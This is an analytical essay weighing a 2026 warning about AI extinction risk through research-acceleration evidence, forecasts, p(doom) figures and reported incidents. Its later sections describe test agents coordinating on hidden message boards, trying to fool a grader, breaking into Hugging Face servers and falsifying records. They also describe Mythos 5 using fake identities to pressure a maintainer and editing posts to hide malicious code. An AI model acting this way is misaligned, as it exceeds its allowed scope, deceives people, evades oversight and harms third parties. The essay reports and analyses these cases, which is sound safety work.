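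Cotra explains that doubling overall progress would take far more than twice the research labour. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress, and only the methods sped up, the methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, tripling the pace with the same chips takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a smaller rise in the pace of new methods and estimates that four to nine times the labour would be needed at the start of the acceleration. After several months at the faster pace, the easier ideas are gone, so the gain in labour now needs to be larger, perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

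The match between the two figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the twelvefold figure is a self-report, a kind of evidence that has misled people before, and the tenfold figure depends heavily on the calculation's starting assumption. If overall progress is assumed to be 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation gives a little over three times the labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

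The estimates have also changed very quickly. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, reviewed the evidence in spring 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity, but Todd preferred an estimate of about 1.6 times, which would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times. He thought Mythos's strong results were more likely a fluke, or the product of an unusually large increase in training compute, than a sign that AI was accelerating research. METR's finding on compute counts against the compute explanation for the past year as a whole.

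The newsletter Understanding AI observes that most benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to check, unlike much human work. Models also now solve nearly everything on some tests, which makes further gains hard to measure. METR's figures cover only well-specified tasks, and it considers their link to broader real-world ability uncertain. It also concluded that AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

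METR's findings show that AI helps researchers and that this help has probably sped up progress at Anthropic substantially. They do not show that AI has fully automated research. Whether this is the beginning of an intelligence explosion depends on whether the pace keeps rising, and one year of faster progress is not enough to tell.

### Google, OpenAI and an attempt without people

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), in the technology outlet Decrypt. Its internal index of capability rose at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and investment by the organisation.

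This is the best evidence against assuming that what METR found at Anthropic is happening everywhere. It also shows why a count of AI-written code is a poor measure of the speed of research. But it is a company's account of itself, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, soon called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He did so in an interview that The News International reported on at the end of November, in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been using the term loosely, for AI that helps to build its successors, or things may have changed since October. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend, but anyone who cites Google as proof that nothing is accelerating has to explain Kavukcuoglu's remark.

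OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement, its models' pretraining *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A lower loss means the model has better captured the patterns in the text. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* so that companies could compare progress and agree on shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same body of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

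GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

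A sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean a sevenfold acceleration in capability, however. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years, but almost entirely through reasoning and the training that follows pretraining. The sevenfold figure therefore compares rapid progress in pretraining with a period when OpenAI was improving its models in other ways.

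The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the record may not correct for that. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but notes that OpenAI admits the test text is small. We also can't tell from a falling loss whether AI researchers, human researchers or larger training runs brought it down. Still, the fall suggests that Anthropic is not alone in moving faster, which makes METR's result harder to dismiss as a quirk of Anthropic's benchmarks.

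Epoch AI has tested more directly how well AI can do research without people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both fell far short and overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the method, and still did not fully solve the task.

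This result is compatible with METR's, because Epoch AI tested for something close to full automation, while METR studied people and AI working together, with people still choosing what to try. An AI system that can't invent a good method may still run fifty variants of a researcher's idea overnight. Companies also have stronger unreleased models and can use far more computing power to run them. But Epoch AI's result still matters for Benton's timetable, because a company that wanted to replace its researchers would need AI that could do what these models failed to do. The overstated write-ups are a further obstacle, since someone would have to check the results.

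### Is the speed-up likely to compound?

People concluded from METR's assessment that full automation is closer than they had thought, and that progress will keep accelerating once it arrives. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who studies intelligence explosions at the research group Forethought, considers the evidence strong for the first conclusion and moderate for the second.

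Davidson breaks the loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. In the earlier arithmetic, *f* combines the first two links, and *d* describes how hard it is to turn research into better AI.

Davidson became much more confident in the link from better AI to more labour. Anthropic's models had gained about two years' worth of progress on the index, and Davidson would have expected so much extra labour to require far more progress than that. The link from research to better AI also looks a little stronger, because some recent gains seem to have come more easily than expected.

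The weak point in this argument is the assumption that more labour produces much more research even when computing power is limited. Progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without extra chips. It does not test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some better methods may also be discoverable only in larger training runs, in which case AI researchers would have to wait for the hardware. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but was not confident of this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that "it could still go either way".

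Cotra argues that as progress speeds up, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so AI has to help them more and more just to maintain the new pace. The speedup will fade if AI's help stops growing, but if the faster pace has lasted a year, that suggests the help has been growing fast enough to sustain it. If the gains compound, Cotra says, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away.

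### Is "the next couple of years" realistic?

Benton's prediction of AI agents smarter than any human dates from September 2026, which gives him until about the autumn of 2028.

The forecast that best supports Benton's warning came from the AI Futures Project on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. Such AI would be close to what Benton describes, and would arrive well before his deadline. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

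They reached this conclusion in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's *research taste*, its skill at choosing what to work on, gives July or September 2027. Growth in the productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff points to mid-2028, and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated points to late 2027. The group's full model, restricted to scenarios in which AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast, gives a median of February 2027. The median is later if the model must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

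These methods agree partly because they rely on the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single influence on their new forecasts, and most of the other figures also come from Anthropic. If the true acceleration is 1.4, or AI is responsible for much less than 80% of it, several of the dates would slip together. Lifland and colleagues' model also has a poor recent record. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times by November. That forecast was too low, but a miss that large is a reason for some distrust of the model in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also guessed too low, expecting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

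Other forecasts range from 2027 to around 2032. In the spring Todd thought that an intelligence explosion would come in three to four years, in 2029 or 2030, if existing trends merely continued, and that it could come in one to two if they accelerated. By November Todd was projecting, from Anthropic's data, near full automation by the end of 2027. The slowest forecast comes from a simple model that Kwa published in February 2026 in METR's *Notes*, a collection of its researchers' rougher work. The model, which predates METR's work at Anthropic, projects that 99% of AI research will be automated around 2032. Someone who gives more weight to Google's steady trend and Epoch AI's test than to Anthropic's benchmarks could still reasonably hold a similar view.

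Benton's timetable is therefore plausible but far from established. He says only that such systems may arrive in time, and forecasters who take METR's estimate at face value would go further. The step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI system smarter than any human at everything is more doubtful. AI research is unusually well suited to automation because a model can run an experiment and read off the score. Running a company or winning a negotiation gives much slower and less clear feedback, so an AI system could outdo every researcher at Anthropic and still be worse than many people at such work. It could also advance the state of the art a long way before anyone outside the company noticed.

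## Could humanity lose control, and what do the probabilities mean?

An AI system could be smarter than any human and still do what people ask of it. Yet Benton gets from AI agents "smarter than any human alive today" to "Humanity may not survive this transition" in three sentences. At least five things have to be true for him to be right:

1. Somebody builds such systems.
2. Some of them are misaligned.
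3. People cannot effectively constrain those systems.
4. The systems act on their goals in ways that take power away from people.
5. People never get that power back, and may not live through losing it.

The first four together amount to *loss of control*, meaning that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off AI systems. The fifth is about what happens afterwards.

### Is superintelligence possible soon?

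METR's measurements at Anthropic, and the forecasts that rely on them, are the best support for the first premise. The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects that premise in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, arguing that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible, and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. The companies reply that their models will work out the rest by improving themselves. Newport dismisses this as an idea that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s.

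An old idea can still be right, and AI now speeds up AI research. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that, in the same week, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the hardest open problems in mathematics, about the equations that describe fluid motion. That makes it harder to believe that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away", though it doesn't settle the matter. Newport makes a better-supported point in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which describes the abilities of language models as jagged, meaning that a model that solves a famous problem may still fail at ordinary work.

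Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September that AI could be dangerous well before it beats people at everything, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Benton's warning may therefore not depend on AI reaching that level.

### Would it have the goals its developers wanted?

Developers train a model by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour, adjusting the model until it scores well. They do not write its goals into it, and different goals can earn the same score. A model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests might learn to write good code, or to make tests pass by any available means. The two look alike until the model finds a way to cheat, and a smarter model will find more ways.

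Researchers at Anthropic say they have not solved alignment. Samuel Marks said they have no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan reported. Evan Hubinger, Benton's former manager, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve it. Their statements deserve weight because both work on the problem and would look better if they had solved it.

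The best evidence on the other side is that newer models seem to follow instructions better. Nolan reports that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI say so, though they concede that the consequences can be worse when a powerful model doesn't follow them. If the trend continued, the second premise would weaken with each generation of models. But the evidence for the trend comes mostly from work that people can check, and they will be able to check less of what a superintelligence does.

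Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, think the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) describes the feared system as one that pursues a harmless request so rigidly that it will deceive or blackmail people to fulfil it. A chess engine can be that rigid because nothing outside the board bears on its goal. But Archer and Suhendra argue that an AI system general enough to cope with the real world would notice that an instruction had become absurd and ask what the person meant.

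This is a good reply to stories in which a superintelligence wrecks the world because it misunderstood a request, but a weaker one to Benton, who fears AI with goals of its own. An AI system could understand its instructions, reflect on them and still pursue something else, just as an embezzler knows what the employer wants and steals anyway. Archer and Suhendra also hold that language models cannot truly reflect and only extend plots that people have begun. Even if that is true, when an AI agent extends a plot by breaking into a server, the break-in is real.

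### Could people constrain it?

Such systems would be hard to supervise because of their speed and number. Dario Amodei uses the term *powerful AI* for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he expects companies to be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 50 times human speed, one copy would do more than a full working week's work in an hour, so a supervisor of a million copies would have more than a million weeks of work to check for every hour that passed.

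Newport objects that companies choose to create this problem. Millions of programmers use AI agents every day without alarm, and OpenAI found no high-severity incidents when it scanned tens of millions of records of coding agents at work. The agents that caused trouble over the summer had hacking tools, a model without its usual guardrails, few checks on their actions and permission to run unsupervised for days. Newport says companies could stop building this narrow kind of agent and lose almost no revenue.

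This is the most practical of the objections, and it may well be right about today's models. But the scan is little evidence about smarter ones. Leaving an agent alone for days is also useful for much besides hacking, and a company that wants AI to do its research overnight has to give it tools and time. Limiting that access would work only if every company with a comparable model did the same, which competition makes difficult.

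Intelligence may also achieve less than Benton assumes. According to a summary by Best of AI, Bryan Cantrill, co-founder of Oxide Computer Company, argued in 2023 that intelligence alone doesn't solve problems, and that engineering also takes resilience, teamwork and optimism. A superintelligence would still depend on chips, electricity and the people who supply them. But an AI system with internet access can hire people or deceive them, so this dependence may slow it down without stopping it.

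The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

### Would it act against people?

Nearly any goal is easier for an AI system to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and much harder to reach once the system is switched off. A system that plans well therefore has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even if it doesn't hate anyone.

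Ajeya Cotra, who helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, thinks that AI agents have moved a long way in this direction. She wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, also quotes her as expecting that within six months the leading agents will probably be able to run covertly inside an AI company, outside its control. But the agents in the attack were cheating on a hacking test, which is very different from seeking power over years, and the rest of the way to a takeover may be much harder than the first half.

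Several writers reject the word "rogue" for such behaviour. Moody calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Anika Collier Navaroli, in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, warns that human-sounding language hides the flaws that people designed into these systems, and cites Associated Press advice that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, adds that the word shifts blame away from OpenAI, because nobody seems to have restricted its agents from doing what they did.

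These writers are right about responsibility. If a company leaves an agent a way onto the internet, the company is to blame when the agent uses it. But the fourth premise does not require an AI system to have feelings or desires. People have lost control of a program that keeps copying itself and blocking attempts to shut it down, whether or not it wants anything. Moody, too, struggled to find other words for what the agents had done. The criticism matters more for the third premise, because if these were ordinary engineering failures, ordinary engineering might prevent more of them.

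### Disempowerment and extinction

Benton says that humanity may not survive, but when he describes what could happen in the next few years, he writes that AI could leave humanity "permanently disempowered". This differs from extinction because people could be healthy, well fed and entertained, and still never again be able to overrule the AI systems that run the economy and the police.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board the day after Coxon resigned, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. If that happens, he says, "most people could die", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He presents these deaths as possible rather than expected, and does not say that everyone could die.

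An AI system that had taken control might kill people because they could still switch it off or build a rival. It might also kill them as a side effect, by using up the land, water and energy they need. Engineered diseases and attacks on infrastructure are the methods that worry experts most. But killing everyone is much harder than killing most people, because some live in very remote places. An AI system that relied on human workers to run its power stations would also lose its electricity if it killed them. A sufficiently powerful system might lose almost nothing by leaving people alone.

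Permanent disempowerment is more likely than extinction caused by an AI system that has seized control, because extinction is only one way that disempowerment could end. Hubinger's estimate covers only human extinction, so it may understate the broader danger that Benton describes. But it might also include extinction caused by people who use AI to make weapons, which requires no loss of control. The news site GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not explain how he thought AI could wipe people out.

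### What insiders said

Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but wrote in the same exchange that "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about AI building smarter AI, which he said "is happening faster than we thought", as Gaydio reported. His two estimates are consistent because a model can be harmless and still help build a dangerous one. In its August risk report, Anthropic similarly judged the risk of catastrophe from AI that does research on its own to be low, but was less confident of this than before, according to Maxwell.

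Marks wrote that AI could cause human extinction, or something similarly bad, "in the next few years". He gave no probability. Others have given one, often under the name *p(doom)*, a person's best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The figures are hard to compare because people do not all mean the same thing by "doom":

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
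| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" |
| Typical machine learning researcher, 2022 | 5% | Extinction or something similarly severe |

The last figure comes from a survey by the research group AI Impacts. When the group asked specifically about people losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer rose from 5% to 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome and so can't be more likely than the outcome itself. Since a change of wording doubled the estimate, the difference between the two figures means little.

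Company heads have been vaguer. In 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no probability and did not describe how extinction would happen, so someone who put the risk at 1% could have signed it. The statement supports Benton's claim that concern reaches the top of these companies, but it does not show that their leaders share Hubinger's estimate.

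### What "more than 10%" means

Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief. He thinks AI killing everyone within ten years is at least as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. He did not measure how often such disasters happen, since none has happened, and he did not present the number as the output of a model. Hinton told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He has also said that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

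This is why some critics want insiders to stop giving probabilities. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic take it for an expert estimate. Epidemiologists in the Covid pandemic had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms, but nobody has anything comparable for extinction by AI. Gold adds that Hubinger left college only in 2019, while Benton defends Hubinger by saying that he has worked on these problems for almost a decade. Neither fact helps much in judging the estimate, because experience improves forecasts mainly when people learn how their earlier ones turned out.

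Gold is right that the number sounds more scientific than it is. But if Hubinger had written only that AI "might" kill everyone, readers could not have told whether he meant one chance in ten or one in a million. His number is good evidence of his beliefs but much weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is, especially since people who already fear AI are more likely to choose his line of work.

If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 1.05% a year. That is slightly more than 1% because people face each year's risk only if they survived the years before. But an even spread does not fit what Hubinger said. If present models pose little risk, most of the danger lies in the years after someone builds a much smarter one. The yearly risk could be close to zero for some time, rise steeply and then fall again if people found a way to control the new systems.

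People who give the same 10% estimate can also disagree widely about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. One person might think superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within the decade and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does. Another might put those chances at 20% and 50%. Both would calculate the overall risk as 10%.

Small disagreements about Benton's five premises compound in a similar way. Suppose someone gives them chances of 70%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 70%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these gives about a 10% chance of permanent disempowerment or worse. Adding ten percentage points to each raises the result to 22%, and subtracting twenty points from each lowers it to 1.5%. These inputs are invented, but they show how people who disagree only moderately about each step can reach very different final estimates. The method can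 also make the risk look too small if people forget that the premises tend to be true together. A company that can't tell what goals its model has will probably also find it harder to constrain the model.

### What could change the estimate

Evidence should change the estimate only if its probability differs between a world heading for disaster and a safe one. Suppose someone starts at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. If they see something twice as likely in the dangerous world, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%. If they instead see something three times as likely in the safe world, the odds become 1 to 27, or under 4%.

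A model that pursued a hidden goal for months across many separate tasks, or evaded a company's monitoring for that long, would be strong evidence of danger. Reassuring evidence could come from a method that reliably revealed goals researchers had secretly planted in test models, or from containment that held while a very capable model tried to break it.

Good behaviour in ordinary safety tests is less reassuring, because models often recognise when they are being tested. Suppose a safe model passes such a test 99% of the time, and a dangerous one passes 95% of the time by behaving well when watched. A pass then lowers the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 9.6%.

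Some insiders have changed their minds. Semafor describes Christiano as having long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, but in September he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In January, Amodei wrote that much stronger action would need better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than existed then. By September, he was calling on the industry to slow down. These changes are more informative than the views of people who have always expected catastrophe, although both men were reacting to much of the same news.

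### Extinction and nearer harms

Other sceptics think that talk of extinction distracts from more realistic harms. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, respected many of the people who signed the 2023 statement, but responded to it in *Existential Risk?* by asking for a conversation about "realistic risks". Cantrill argued that year that the risk of extinction was too small to worry about, and that people should focus instead on problems AI could make worse, such as racism and economic dislocation.

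This objection depends partly on how small the risk is. With about eight billion people alive, even a 0.1% chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, so a sceptic who thinks Hubinger's estimate is a hundred times too high still has reason to want precautions. But people could use the same arithmetic to justify almost anything by applying it to every disaster they can imagine. Amodei warns that believing no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake leads to a backlash in practice. He also admits that people who doubt the risks may be right, and wants limited rules while the evidence develops.

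The two kinds of danger also overlap. Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" but still wants outside intervention, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. Newport thinks this led to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was desperate for progress on a hacking test it considered a milestone on the way to superintelligence.

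## The incidents Benton cites and the case for mandatory reporting

The more serious of the two incidents Benton cites happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, the *flag*, to prove that it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its products use to limit hacking, because it wanted to see the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

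Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some took more risks the longer they worked.

### Two months of warning signs

The trouble started during training, on a much more ordinary task. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it could not open. It tried to get around its restrictions to reach them, and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in a shared internal system asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and by late May they were using this improvised message board to share ways to get onto the internet.

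A team at OpenAI noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff who responded traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board. They advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the shared system. OpenAI took the system offline and repaired it, which also wiped the message board. The leaders handling the response did not realize that agents had been communicating on the board. Testing resumed on 7 July.

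By the following evening the agents had built a new message board. On 10 July one of them found several Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet. Over the next three days agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They also copied four private code repositories and some internal data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only on 19 July, when they had turned back to its own network and were gaining administrator access to a research cluster. It linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and told the public the next day. OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until about nine days after they first broke in, and by then Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. This is good evidence for Benton's claim that a company could lose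 control of its systems without the public knowing.

### What METR added to OpenAI's account

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) accepted responsibility and called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident". It said the models were "hyperfocused" on stealing the test's solutions. It did not say how many agents had taken part, that they had worked together or that staff had seen warning signs in May and June. Later in the summer, OpenAI described the earlier message boards in a conference talk.

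Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reported that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) said people had previously assumed that only one or two agents were involved.

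METR also corrected the reported motive for the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. But they believed the automated grader would reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how an agent had got the flag, so the attack gained them nothing.

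The agents cooperated to reach milestones that METR thinks they probably could not have reached alone. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90% quickly joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. About 7% of the agents whose records METR studied had falsified parts of those records. All the falsifications METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed better ones.

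OpenAI gave the investigation a narrow scope. METR examined the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the records. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the signs in May and June.

### Anthropic's models and the British test

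Benton's other example is that Anthropic's models have been "socially engineering" people on the internet, or tricking them into helping with an attack. He links to an assessment Anthropic published on 9 September. The assessment covers four incidents but expressly excludes the one that best fits his description, which took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

Anthropic found the first three of its four incidents because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It began searching its records on 23 July and had found all three by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each case Anthropic had told a model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

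- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. It stayed online for about an hour, ran on 15 real systems and gave the model access to a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it realised that the target was real.

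Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, among records that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

AISI's incident began with a routine hacking test. AISI ran 122 trials on seven models, with their usual hacking safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In 10 of the trials, agents took unauthorised actions involving real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

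In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and shut everything down within about an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

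Nobody had told the model either to deceive anyone or not to. In some trials, a mistake in the instructions also made it look as if the model could complete the task only by going out of bounds. The mistake only partly explains the behavior, because the model sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed.

AISI then replayed the scenario in simulation to find out whether Mythos 5 had believed its victims were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that the people were part of the test, and gave bad arguments for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. The researchers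 saw similar behaviour in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was particularly bad.

These results make "it thought it was a game" a poor excuse. Anthropic used that excuse on 30 July, when it described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also judged Mythos 5 to have shown severe overreach and dishonesty in AISI's test.

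Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI, told CTech that the AISI case suggests Anthropic "does not have as good a handle on its models as it thinks". Anthropic has conceded much of this, writing that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

### Was Anthropic lucky?

Benton says Anthropic has escaped anything as bad as the Hugging Face attack "partly" through luck, and the company's own experiments give this claim some support. In July, Anthropic found it encouraging that its newest model stopped attacking once it identified the target as real. Researchers later re-ran the model from various points in the same incident, and on most runs it continued the attack. Anthropic now says the original result "may have been a lucky outcome".

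Chance also limited the damage from the malicious package. Mythos 5 did not select the 15 systems that installed the package and had no way to identify them, so it could have reached a hospital as easily as a security company.

AISI's test is the fairest comparison because it put models from both companies in the same situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. If both models were equally likely to misbehave and the trials were independent, a gap that large in this direction would arise less than 2% of the time. But the trials weren't independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The mistakes in the instructions may also have affected one model more than the other. Even so, these results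 don't support the conclusion that Anthropic has a lighter record because its models behave better.

There are other explanations besides luck. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once, all connected to a shared system where they could leave messages. OpenAI thinks their habit of seeking each other out spread from training in which agents were meant to cooperate. In all four incidents Anthropic assessed, a single copy of Claude worked alone and reached the internet through a connection people had left open. Anthropic also searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing worse. A swarm needs particular conditions, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic had created them.

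Still, one agent in AISI's test left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, so the models may lack only the opportunity to cooperate. Benton's "partly" seems right, because luck affected how much damage Anthropic's incidents did, but so did the way each company ran its tests, which helped determine how large the incidents could become.

### From hacking tests to ordinary use

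One incident proves that something can happen, but is little evidence of how often it does. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, said after the first disclosures that two in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern", but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

The rate depends almost entirely on which cases one counts. In its first search, Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, an Anthropic model went out of bounds in about one trial in five. Both figures are correct, but AISI combined a very capable model, a hard task, open internet access and no hacking safeguards, while most of the runs Anthropic searched lacked at least one of these.

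Most of the conditions behind these incidents are absent in ordinary use. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and it found that the hacking filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. OpenAI says its product safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack. The companies ran these tests themselves, with hindsight, but the safeguards would probably have had some effect.

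The spreadsheet task is a reason not to dismiss the incidents as a quirk of hacking tests. The agent that first tried to get around OpenAI's restrictions was doing office work, and it tried this because someone had given it a task it could not finish. Such tasks are common, because people send dead links and forget attachments every day.

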